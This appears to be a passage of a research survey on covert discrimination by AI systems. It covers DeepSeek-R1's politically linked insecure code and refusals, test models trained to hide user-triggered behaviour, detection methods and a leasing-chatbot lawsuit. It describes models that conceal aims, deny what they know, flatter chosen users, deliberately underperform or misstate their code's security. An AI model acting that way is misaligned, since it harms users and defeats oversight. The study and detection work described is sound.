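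That 52% comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

The finding on race is also uncertain. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of answers to Black patients and 14.3% of answers to White patients. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. In the diabetes case with laboratory results, the assistant failed to send four of eight Black patients to the emergency department, compared with one of eight White patients. With so few answers, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

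## DeepSeek-R1's less secure code for groups out of favour with Beijing

Some personal details should affect an assistant's answer, as a patient's age can in medical advice, but a client's religion or politics does not change the right way to store a password. If a model writes less secure software for some clients, they get worse service for no technical reason. Those clients are unlikely to notice, because a program with a security flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it.

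*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write vulnerable code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Examples were Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in north-west China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans). The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike published its study that November, but the Washington Post had reported some of the figures two months earlier. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from 17 September.

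### 121 descriptions of the client

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as cryptography and web development. It sent each task to DeepSeek-R1 with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions of the prompt also described the client, for example as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These client descriptions were irrelevant to the task.

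The published list has 12 options for the kind of organisation and nine for the place or group, with "none" among the options in both cases. That makes 108 combinations, and 13 named companies and non-governmental organisations bring the total to 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike ran each of the 50 tasks five times with every description, which gave 30,250 outputs per model, or 250 for each description.

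This is a large matched-pair test. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of R1 because DeepSeek's app and online service might add their own filters.

Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person at CrowdStrike checked the grader by scoring 85 randomly chosen outputs, and it was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Grading errors that affect all clients equally could make a difference between them harder to detect but would not create one. However, CrowdStrike does not say whether the grader had access to the client's identity. If it did, this information might have biased its scores, as it did with OpenAI's grader. For example, it might have graded code for a power plant more strictly.

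### Vulnerable code and refusals

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when it was given no description of the client. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%.

In one example, R1 was asked to write code that handles PayPal payments. It produced a secure program when the prompt named no client. For a financial institution based in Tibet, it wrote secret values directly into the program, used an unsafe method to read customers' data, and produced code that was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. It still told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices.

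CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every version. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. This comparison is only an illustration, because the Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive terms and CrowdStrike gives no matching figures for the football site.

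R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could see what came before a refusal. The model would draw up a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, and then reply only that it could not assist. Sometimes R1 described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" in its reasoning but went on to focus on the technical request anyway. CrowdStrike had added no outside filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model itself and called them an "intrinsic kill switch".

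The refusals are much stronger evidence than the increase in vulnerable code. The gap between refusal rates of 45% and almost zero is far too large to be chance, and detecting a refusal takes little judgment. The refusals are also less covert, because a Falun Gong member can see that R1 has refused, though not that it would have written the same program for someone else.

### Could the increase be chance?

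CrowdStrike says that several descriptions significantly changed the rate of vulnerable code, but it gives R1's rate for only one of them and does not publish the tests. The calculations below are therefore not CrowdStrike's. They treat every output as independent and assume that the baseline also comes from 250 outputs.

The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is

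√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.8 points. The increase is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. In a single planned comparison, that would just count as significant, with a probability of about 3% if the description had no effect. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 descriptions with the baseline, and three or four of them would probably differ from it this much by chance. The usual correction for 120 comparisons requires about 3.5 standard errors, which here means an increase of about 14 points.

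The Tibetan description also changed two things at once, the industry and the place. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarized the Washington Post's article, gave a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no group named. For one run on behalf of Islamic State, the rate was 42.1%. If these figures come from the same tests, they allow a closer comparison:

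| Comparison | Rates | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no description | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 points | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet, against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 points | 1.1 |
| Control system for Islamic State, against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 points | 3.4 |

On this reading, mentioning Tibet added 11 vulnerable programs out of 250, which could easily be chance.

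The Islamic State figure is larger but harder to interpret. R1 refused 61% of that group's requests, so the 42.1% can only be a share of the programs it did write, probably fewer than 100. Those programs may come from a different mix of tasks, which would make the comparison with other groups less fair. A model also has good reason to refuse a terrorist organisation, so this is the least troubling example of unequal treatment.

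Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, because CrowdStrike published the rate for one specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Uren assumed the other rates were lower. The Islamic State figure shows at least one was higher, but the criticism still applies to Tibet.

### Pooling the results

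CrowdStrike probably has better evidence than it published. Each place or group appears with 12 kinds of organisation, so pooling the results across them would give 3,000 outputs for Tibet and 3,000 with no group named. An average increase of 4 percentage points would then be almost four standard errors. Pooling would also leave eight comparisons to correct for instead of 120.

However, those 3,000 outputs would come from only 50 tasks, and a model often solves the same task the same way each time. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) gives an extreme example from its tests of code security. When several models were asked to write code that loads a settings file, all 25 programs written without any industry context used an unsafe method. In six of the nine tasks, the testing software found no flaws. Running one of these tasks another hundred times would reveal little about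 how a model handles a different one.

A better analysis compares each task with itself. For task *i*, let

*d*ᵢ = (share of vulnerable programs with the group named) − (share without it).

The estimated effect is the average of the 50 values of *d*ᵢ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √50. If the effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with about 1 point if all 3,000 outputs were independent. Comparing each task with itself also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, which can make a small effect easier to detect. The figure of 2.2 standard errors for Tibet could therefore be too high or too low, and only the results for each task could show which.

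CrowdStrike has not published those results, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells security products, and its *Securing AI-Generated Code with Multiple Self-Learning AI Agents* (2025) describes its work on tools that find flaws in AI-written code. This interest makes access to the data more important, though it is no reason to reject the study.

### A side effect of political training

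If the difference is real, it must come from training, because the system prompt contained no instruction to treat anyone worse. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow such rules, and that R1 unintentionally learned to associate terms such as "Falun Gong" with something bad. When a prompt contains these terms, the model may then behave worse in general, which includes writing worse code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others.

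There is good evidence for the first part of this explanation:

- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status. R1 failed all 10 questions in both Chinese and English, while an earlier DeepSeek model passed five in Chinese. R1's written reasoning repeated official Chinese positions.
- *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly from theirs on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about US politics.
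- *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored far fewer of them. The comparison favours V3, since the researchers had chosen the prompts for R1's behaviour.

DeepSeek's newer models still behave this way. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded criticism of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with the requests involving criticism more often than with the harmless ones.

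None of these studies measured the security of code, so the second part of the explanation remains a hypothesis. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of activations in R1 linked to alignment with the Chinese government, and tested how strengthening or weakening it changed R1's answers to 30 political questions. An examiner could test the hypothesis by weakening this pattern while R1 writes code for a Tibetan client. If the code became as secure as the code R1 writes for other clients, CrowdStrike's explanation would be much more convincing.

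Other research makes an accidental link of this kind plausible. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that ordinary training can accidentally give models weaknesses that resemble deliberately planted triggers. In code search, for example, certain strings made insecure programs rank higher in the results. The paper tested how models read and retrieve code, so it does not show that the same thing happens when R1 writes code.

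An accidental difference can harm the client as much as a deliberate one, but it is harder to trace. If the difference was accidental, DeepSeek's staff would have set out to control political answers, and their instructions would not mention insecure code. Standard coding tests would also miss the problem, because they don't vary the client. The result would still resemble disparate treatment, since naming the group would itself change the service.

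### Sabotage and other explanations

Researchers have trained test models to secretly treat some users worse, so deliberate sabotage is technically possible. CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. R1 also refused almost half of Falun Gong's requests, which is evidence against sabotage because a saboteur would want the group to use the flawed code. The small increase in insecure code is less informative, since a careful saboteur might want an effect that is hard to detect.

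Political reactions went further than CrowdStrike's own claims. The think tank FDD (2025) said the report highlighted combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the research showed that the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US security. Uren thought this was not entirely justified on technical grounds. The study contains no evidence of what DeepSeek intended.

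Another possible explanation, raised by the Washington Post, is that R1 was trained on more good code from the United States than from Tibet. CrowdStrike's list of descriptions cannot rule this out, because every place or group on it except the United States is politically sensitive in China. Testing a description such as "based in Bhutan" would show whether R1 does worse for any place that rarely appears in its training data. The change in the Western models' rates when the prompt mentioned Tibet would also be useful, but CrowdStrike published only their rates without sensitive terms.

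DeepSeek's code can get worse for reasons unrelated to political disfavour. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model's code broke more rules of good practice when the request was in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish than when it was in English. Hostility towards Beijing's opponents would not explain why requests in Chinese got worse code.

Training almost certainly caused the Falun Gong refusals. Based on the published figures, there is a serious possibility that the increase in vulnerable code is due to chance, and a side effect of training is a more plausible explanation than sabotage.

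### A failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes two researchers' four attempts to reproduce the effect. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its sensitive descriptions and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs of each. They then replaced the 1-to-5 scale with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw in each task. Neither method showed a noticeable difference.

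Their third attempt tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general. The model solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the researchers added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they again found no noticeable difference on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a collection of security tests that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

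These results weaken CrowdStrike's claim but do not refute it. With 100 outputs per description and a 19% baseline, the first attempt had only about a 28% chance of detecting an 8.2-point increase. With 282 samples, the chance was about 64% under the same assumptions. The researchers point out that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

The baseline was also very different. In the first attempt, the grader rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even with no sensitive description, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the programs agreed that most were insecure. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike doesn't state its threshold, so the two teams may have measured different things.

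The results may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that the version of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not give the unusual answers on Chinese politics that the other version gave. A replication that uses a hosted copy could miss an effect that exists in the model CrowdStrike downloaded.

### Changing only the industry

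Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether naming an industry affects the security of the code models write, without mentioning any political group. They gave seven models nine programming tasks, first in neutral terms and then in the language of eight sectors, such as healthcare, energy and nuclear power. They ran each version five times, for a total of 5,355 requests, and checked the answers with two programs that scan code for known types of flaws.

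The scanners flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of those written for a named industry. Neither this difference nor the difference for any single sector was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more in any one sector, so it might have missed an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported. But all eight sectors had slightly lower rates than the neutral programs, so the results don't support the idea that naming critical infrastructure makes code less secure.

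The scanners also missed many flaws. The researchers manually checked 90 programs from the six tasks in which the scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. These flaws were no more common in the industry versions.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study provides very little evidence about R1 itself. They used the AWS version, and 57% of its answers were empty. They attribute this to the model's behaviour, but they had also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it starts writing code. Only six of R1's 327 programs were flagged for flaws, too few to compare sectors.

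### When the prompt describes the user

CrowdStrike's prompts described the client who would receive the software, not the person using the assistant. An operator might put such a description in a coding tool's system prompt. An assistant's memory could record that a user builds websites for a Tibetan charity, but CrowdStrike did not test whether R1 would respond to a stored note in the same way. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) examined how ChatGPT and Gemini respond to memories that record a user's preference for unsafe programming methods. Unlike a note about a charity, those memories specify how the code should be written.

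Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, came closer to testing a user profile by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B that they were assisting a developer with a particular background. The 18 backgrounds combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. Each model received 1,055 programming problems, once with each background and once with none.

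The researchers found no systematic differences in security between the groups. A scanner flagged 40 minor issues in Gemini's programs, too few to compare. It flagged 916 in GPT-OSS's programs, with 34 to 71 for each background and 48 when no background was given. The researchers report no statistical test of that range. If the issues were independent, 71 would be more than three standard deviations above the average, but one badly written program can contain several issues. The study is also a weak test of security because its tasks came from programming contests, which rarely involve passwords, payments or databases.

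The share of problems solved did change when a background was added. Gemini solved 67.6% with no background and an average of 66.0% with one. All 18 backgrounds lowered its score, but the drop was statistically significant only for a junior, non-binary Indian developer, at 3.6 points. GPT-OSS did better with every background, rising from 36.7% to an average of 41.2%. Much of that gain may be an artefact of unfinished answers, which the percentages appear to count as wrong. The model left 275 answers unfinished with no background and an average of about 203 with one.

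Gemini's code also scored lower on an index of how easy a program is to maintain. The score was 75.6 with no background given, 71.4 for a senior Spanish woman and 65.8 for a junior one. Gupta and colleagues warn that comments in the user's own language may have affected this index. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences on it.

Both models often mentioned the user's background in their reasoning but not in the answer. Gemini referred to nationality in 30% of its written reasoning but in fewer than 9% of its answers, and GPT-OSS did so in 70% of its reasoning and 17% of its answers. A developer who saw only the finished program usually couldn't tell that the model had taken their nationality into account.

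## Test models trained to treat some users differently in secret

Two researchers looked for the effect CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1 and found nothing, but they could not tell whether the effect was absent or their tests had missed it. To learn how good a test is, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. So they train test models, often called model organisms, to behave differently under a hidden condition, then see whether an examiner who doesn't know the condition can find it. In a few of these models, the condition is a fact about the user.

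### Two models with a hidden condition

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made two such models from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One slants its policy advice towards redistribution, but only when the user both claims an official federal role, such as a job at the US Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. When a user discloses acute emotional distress, such as severe depression or a bereavement, the other model turns romantic and exploits that distress.

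The researchers consider both behaviours realistic threats. Someone who planted a political slant might want it to appear only for users who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it. A federal job is not a protected trait, but severe depression can count as a disability, so the romantic model comes closer to the discrimination that equality laws cover. Users who got the romantic replies would not know that other people never get them. According to the researchers, even someone inspecting the replies could mistake them for ordinary flattery.

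### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Activation-matched finetuning, the detection method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, requires no guess about the trigger or the behaviour. It compares the suspect model's activations with those of an "anchor", a public model that the examiner trusts to be clean. It has four steps:

1. The examiner collects roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. A hidden condition is rare by design, so these prompts are very unlikely to meet it.
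2. The examiner trains the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on those prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden one.
3. The examiner gives both models a new and broader set of prompts and measures how much their activations differ on each.
4. The examiner ranks the prompts by this difference and reads the top of the list for clues.

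For a prompt *x*, one version of the difference is

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*a*ₗ(*x*), *b*ₗ(*x*))],

where *a*ₗ and *b*ₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, one of the successive stages of computation. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing to the score. The examiner takes this measurement at the end of the prompt, before the suspect has written a word.

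The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts each, on subjects from education policy to the death of a parent, and ranked the groups for every suspect model. They scored each ranking by how near the relevant groups were to the top, with 1 for a perfect order.

| Result | Federal-role model | Romantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that meet the hidden condition, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts | 7.0 | 7.7 |
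| Similar prompts that do not meet it | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Ranking score for all 518 groups (random order) | 0.62 (0.31) | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Ranking score for the top ten (random order) | 0.32 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.02) |

Both rankings are far better than chance, but Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how often an examiner using the method would correctly identify a tampered model or wrongly flag a clean one. In all eight of their models with planted triggers, prompts containing the trigger scored above 1.645 standard deviations, the threshold for the top 5% of a bell curve. An examiner would not have those prompts, and could not use the threshold to flag tampered models, because about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it in any model.

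The clues to the romantic model would be hard to miss. Prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8 standard deviations above average, and those about a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.4. For the federal-role model, the groups of prompts that the researchers highlight scored only 2.8 to 3.1. If the scores of the 518 groups followed a bell curve, one or two would be that high by chance, so an examiner could easily overlook the real clues or follow false ones.

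The test was also somewhat easier than a real examination. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had specified a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger. Claude also judged which groups were relevant to each hidden behaviour, and no one checked its labels against a second judge's.

### What the method requires

The examiner needs the suspect's internal activations, which only its developer has unless the model is available to download, so a ChatGPT or Claude user could not run the test. Each examination also takes a short training run, and the anchor should be closely related to the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined the romantic model with an anchor from Meta's Llama family, none of the top ten groups on the cosine measure were relevant. Their suspects had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during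 training), so it is unclear how well the method works on the much larger models behind popular assistants.

An attacker who knows about the method might try to train a model to evade it. When the researchers tried this with another test model, its hidden behaviour appeared in fewer than half of the cases where it was meant to. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model and one kind of evasion.

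### Why two facts together are hard to find

The federal-role model would pass many matched-pair tests. If an examiner asks for a recipe and changes only the user's employer, the answer stays the same. If the user has no stated job and the examiner changes only the question, from recipes to tax policy, the slant still doesn't appear. Writing *F* for the federal role and *P* for the policy question,

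effect(*F*) = 0, effect(*P*) = 0, but effect(*F* and *P*) ≠ 0.

Claude 3 Opus showed a similar pattern without anyone planting it, in its answers to less educated Iranian users.

Testing every combination is impractical because the 518 groups of prompts make 133,903 pairs, and each pair needs several answers. Sampling real conversations helps little, since few contain both facts. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without access to a model's internals missed narrowly targeted loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to favour a particular person or organisation.

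Activation matching narrows the search because prompts that only resemble the trigger also score highly. In the federal-role model, prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. Each met half of the condition, and neither reliably produced the slant. An examiner who paired the 26 highest-scoring groups would have only 325 pairs to try. The examiner would still have to suspect that two clues belong together. Haselhorst and colleagues have sketched an automated search for such combinations but have not tested it.

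### A model that assumes the user's gender and denies it

Asking a model what it assumes about the user may produce a worthless answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer every personal question as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. When the researchers asked a version that assumed a female user about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information about it.

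To check that the training had worked, the researchers asked questions with two possible answers. The right answer depended on the user's gender, and the wording gave no hint of it. The trained models did about as well as the original model when it was told the gender. Without that information, the original model did little better than guessing.

The model makes the same assumption about everyone, so this behaviour does not depend on the user's identity. A matched-pair test with male and female names might find no difference, even though half of the users would get advice meant for someone else. The advice might not look odd either, since the researchers note that the answers often seem harmless.

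They then gave a smaller model, the examiner, various kinds of evidence and asked it to guess the gender. With the best techniques, it guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. In one, the examiner wrote the opening words of the tested model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the tested model finished the sentence. In another, the tested model had to write the user's next message instead of its own. Tools that read the tested model's activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using what it has learned about gender.

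The 90% figure comes from a very easy version of the task. The examiner already knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options, so guessing would have been right half the time. A real examiner would not know which trait to ask about, or whether there was a secret. Ordinary chat apps also don't let users write the beginning of the assistant's reply.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the examiners are not told what the hidden behaviour is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, in which four teams of people examined a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model, whose hidden aim had nothing to do with who the user was. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, a model's answers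 alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

People cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours and had the agent examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool.

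One of the 14 behaviours depends on the user. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reproduced it, quotes the rule that users who claim to do AI safety research at Anthropic get only positive feedback on their ideas, while everyone else, including people at OpenAI and DeepMind, gets normal, nuanced feedback. The users who get only praise receive worse service, because the model doesn't point out the flaws in their work.

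The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read activations helped. When it could make the model write the user's side of many conversations, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. This clue came from the conversations or documents used to train the model, so a difference that arose as a side effect of ordinary training might not produce one.

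Models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing were much harder to examine. On these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

### Searching for the behaviour instead of the user

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a method that does not require the examiner to know who triggers a behaviour. The examiner guesses the behaviour, writes blatant examples of it, and trains the suspect on them while allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a clean model. The measure is

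*R* = (strength of the behaviour after limited training) / (strength after full training).

The method distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the clean model they were based on, including the one that flatters Anthropic researchers. For that model, the training examples showed an assistant endorsing ideas despite evidence against them. The researchers chose the seven partly because their hidden behaviours were clear, and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

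Limited training and activation matching could complement each other in detecting covert discrimination. Limited training might reveal that a model has a habit of giving poor advice, but not who receives it. Activation matching might help identify those users by showing who sets off unusual activity, though not how the model treats them.

### Planted bias by race, gender and age

The test models closest to real discrimination are medical ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour low doses for Asian patients, rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, or aggressive treatment for young patients. The biases were partial. To qualify, a model trained to be biased by race had to choose the low dose in at least 60% of test questions about Asian patients and no more than 30% of matching questions that didn't mention the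 patient was Asian. The original model chose the low dose in about a quarter of each set.

An AI agent then examined 163 of these models. It was told that each was a medical model that might be biased, but not how. Another model compared the agent's conclusions with the true bias and scored them from 1 to 5. The agent was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. With one age-biased model, it spent a whole run investigating a spurious link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age.

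The agent did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the trait more often, which explains much of this pattern. The reasoning behind biased answers gave race as a reason 79% of the time in the race models, gender 44% of the time in the gender models, and age only 9% of the time in the age models. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to catch age bias of this kind. Age is also a legitimate factor in medical decisions, so an examiner has less reason to suspect an answer that depends on it.

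The agent could declare a model clean, but all 163 models had a planted bias, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would report bias in a clean model.

### Released models

Researchers built all of these models for experiments, and Wang and colleagues state that none of theirs will be used in a real clinic. No deployed model is publicly known to contain a trigger planted against a protected group. The nearest case is DeepSeek-R1's less secure code, but that effect is uncertain, and CrowdStrike considered sabotage unlikely.

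*BadFair* (2024) and *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describe laboratory attacks that make a model unfair to a chosen group only when a trigger is present. *Anchoring Bias* warns that routine evaluation would not reveal the unfairness.

Researchers have also tried the new detection methods on models that companies released. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics produced the largest difference of any group in Qwen2.5, and a much weaker signal in an early DeepSeek model. They caution that this cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. Kane and colleagues' method detected two hidden behaviours that other researchers had already found, neither of which targets a protected group: expressions of distress in Google's Gemma 3 and false claims of having run code in Qwen3.6.

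These checks covered a handful of open models and did not search systematically for discrimination.

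## A leasing chatbot that turned away tenants with housing vouchers

An operator can treat some users worse by writing the rule into its own product, without training or tampering with a model. In September 2023, Elizabeth Richardson, a tenant, and Open Communities, a fair-housing non-profit near Chicago, sued the national landlord Harbor Group Management in the federal court for northern Illinois, accusing it of doing this. They also sued several related companies and PERQ, which supplied the landlord's chatbot.

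### What the chatbot told applicants

Richardson uses a Housing Choice Voucher, often called Section 8. The US government gives these vouchers to people on low incomes to cover part of their rent, including in private housing. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial income based housing discrimination* (2023) reported that she applied to rent at Northgate Crossing, a Harbor complex in the suburb of Wheeling. The leasing chatbot on the company's website told her it would not accept her voucher, according to Open Communities (2024).

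The chatbot used preprogrammed replies. According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), when it detected that an applicant had a voucher, it automatically announced a blanket ban on vouchers. Someone at one of the companies must have written or approved these refusals, so training cannot explain them.

After Richardson complained, Open Communities spent more than six months testing Harbor's chatbots in several states. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports over 100 instances in which the software turned away people who asked about vouchers. Open Communities, however, later described an investigation of refusals at over 100 properties, which would show a wider practice than 100 refusals at a few buildings.

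A preprogrammed chatbot gives the same answer every time, so one saved chat is enough to show the rule at one property without statistics, and chats at other properties show that it is company policy. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the plaintiff, and the case ended before a court could examine it.

The rule was also visible to anyone who mentioned a voucher. Richardson knew that the company had refused her and why, so she could complain. But she could not see that applicants elsewhere were getting the same reply, or that most of the people affected were probably Black.

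### Why a rule about vouchers may discriminate by race

Harbor's alleged policy did not mention race. In its complaint, Open Communities accused the companies of "intentionally" rejecting vouchers, not of setting out to reject Black renters. It argued that the policy still had a discriminatory effect, because Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. It also said that voucher holders were disproportionately Black in every region where the companies used the chatbot, by a factor of two to ten.

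A short calculation shows how unevenly such a rule can fall. If *b* is the Black share of voucher holders and *p* the Black share of the population, a Black resident is

(*b* / *p*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*))

times as likely as any other resident to hold a voucher. With *b* = 0.78 and *p* = 0.14, roughly the Black share of Illinois's population, the answer is about 22. A court would want a narrower comparison, between people who could otherwise have rented from Harbor, and the ratio there might be quite different.

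Because this is a disparate-impact claim, the landlord could defend the rule by arguing, for example, that the voucher programme's inspections and paperwork cost too much. The lawsuit never required a judge to weigh such a defence.

Open Communities also cited a warning from the National Fair Housing Alliance that landlords may ban vouchers to hide racial discrimination. Using vouchers as a deliberate proxy for race would be disparate treatment. Proving it would require evidence of the landlord's motives, such as internal emails, and the public accounts of the case describe none.

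A matched-pair test that changed only the applicant's name would have found nothing wrong with this chatbot, because Black and White applicants with the same voucher status would have received the same answer. An examiner has to vary whether the applicant has a voucher, then use population data to work out whom the refusals mostly affect. Hiding the applicant's race from the software would not have helped, because the refusals depended on the voucher.

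### The claim against PERQ and the settlement

Open Communities alleged that the landlord and PERQ, its "technology solutions collaborator," had together used the chatbot to identify and reject voucher holders. PERQ's alleged role matters because a software firm can apply the same rule for many landlords at once. No court decided whether PERQ was liable.

The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. Evanston Now reported its main terms:

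- Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher holders "based solely on their source of income".
- For two years, Harbor would report voucher applications and denials to Open Communities in eight states, including Illinois, California and Virginia.
- PERQ agreed not to provide any client with a leasing chatbot that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders.
- Open Communities would help both companies write new replies to questions about vouchers.

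The companies did not admit wrongdoing, kept any payment confidential, and said they had settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation". The settlement therefore does not prove the allegations, although the agreement to rewrite the chatbot's replies is consistent with Open Communities' account of the old ones.

PERQ's promise has the widest effect because it covers all of the firm's clients. The reports on denials are also useful, because a landlord could correct its chatbot and still have staff reject the same applicants later. However, the reports would not include people who gave up before applying, and the two-year period ended in early 2026.

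### The same rule in a system prompt

Leasing chatbots have changed since Richardson used one. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to landlords, explains that many now combine scripted safeguards with a language model that writes its own replies. An operator could, for example, instruct such a model to tell applicants with vouchers that the waiting list is about six months long and not to offer them a viewing.

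A voucher holder who asked about a two-bedroom flat would then get a friendly message about the waiting list, while someone else might get an appointment for Saturday. Neither would see the instruction. An applicant in Richardson's position would probably conclude that the building was full and look elsewhere, and Open Communities would have received no complaint to investigate.

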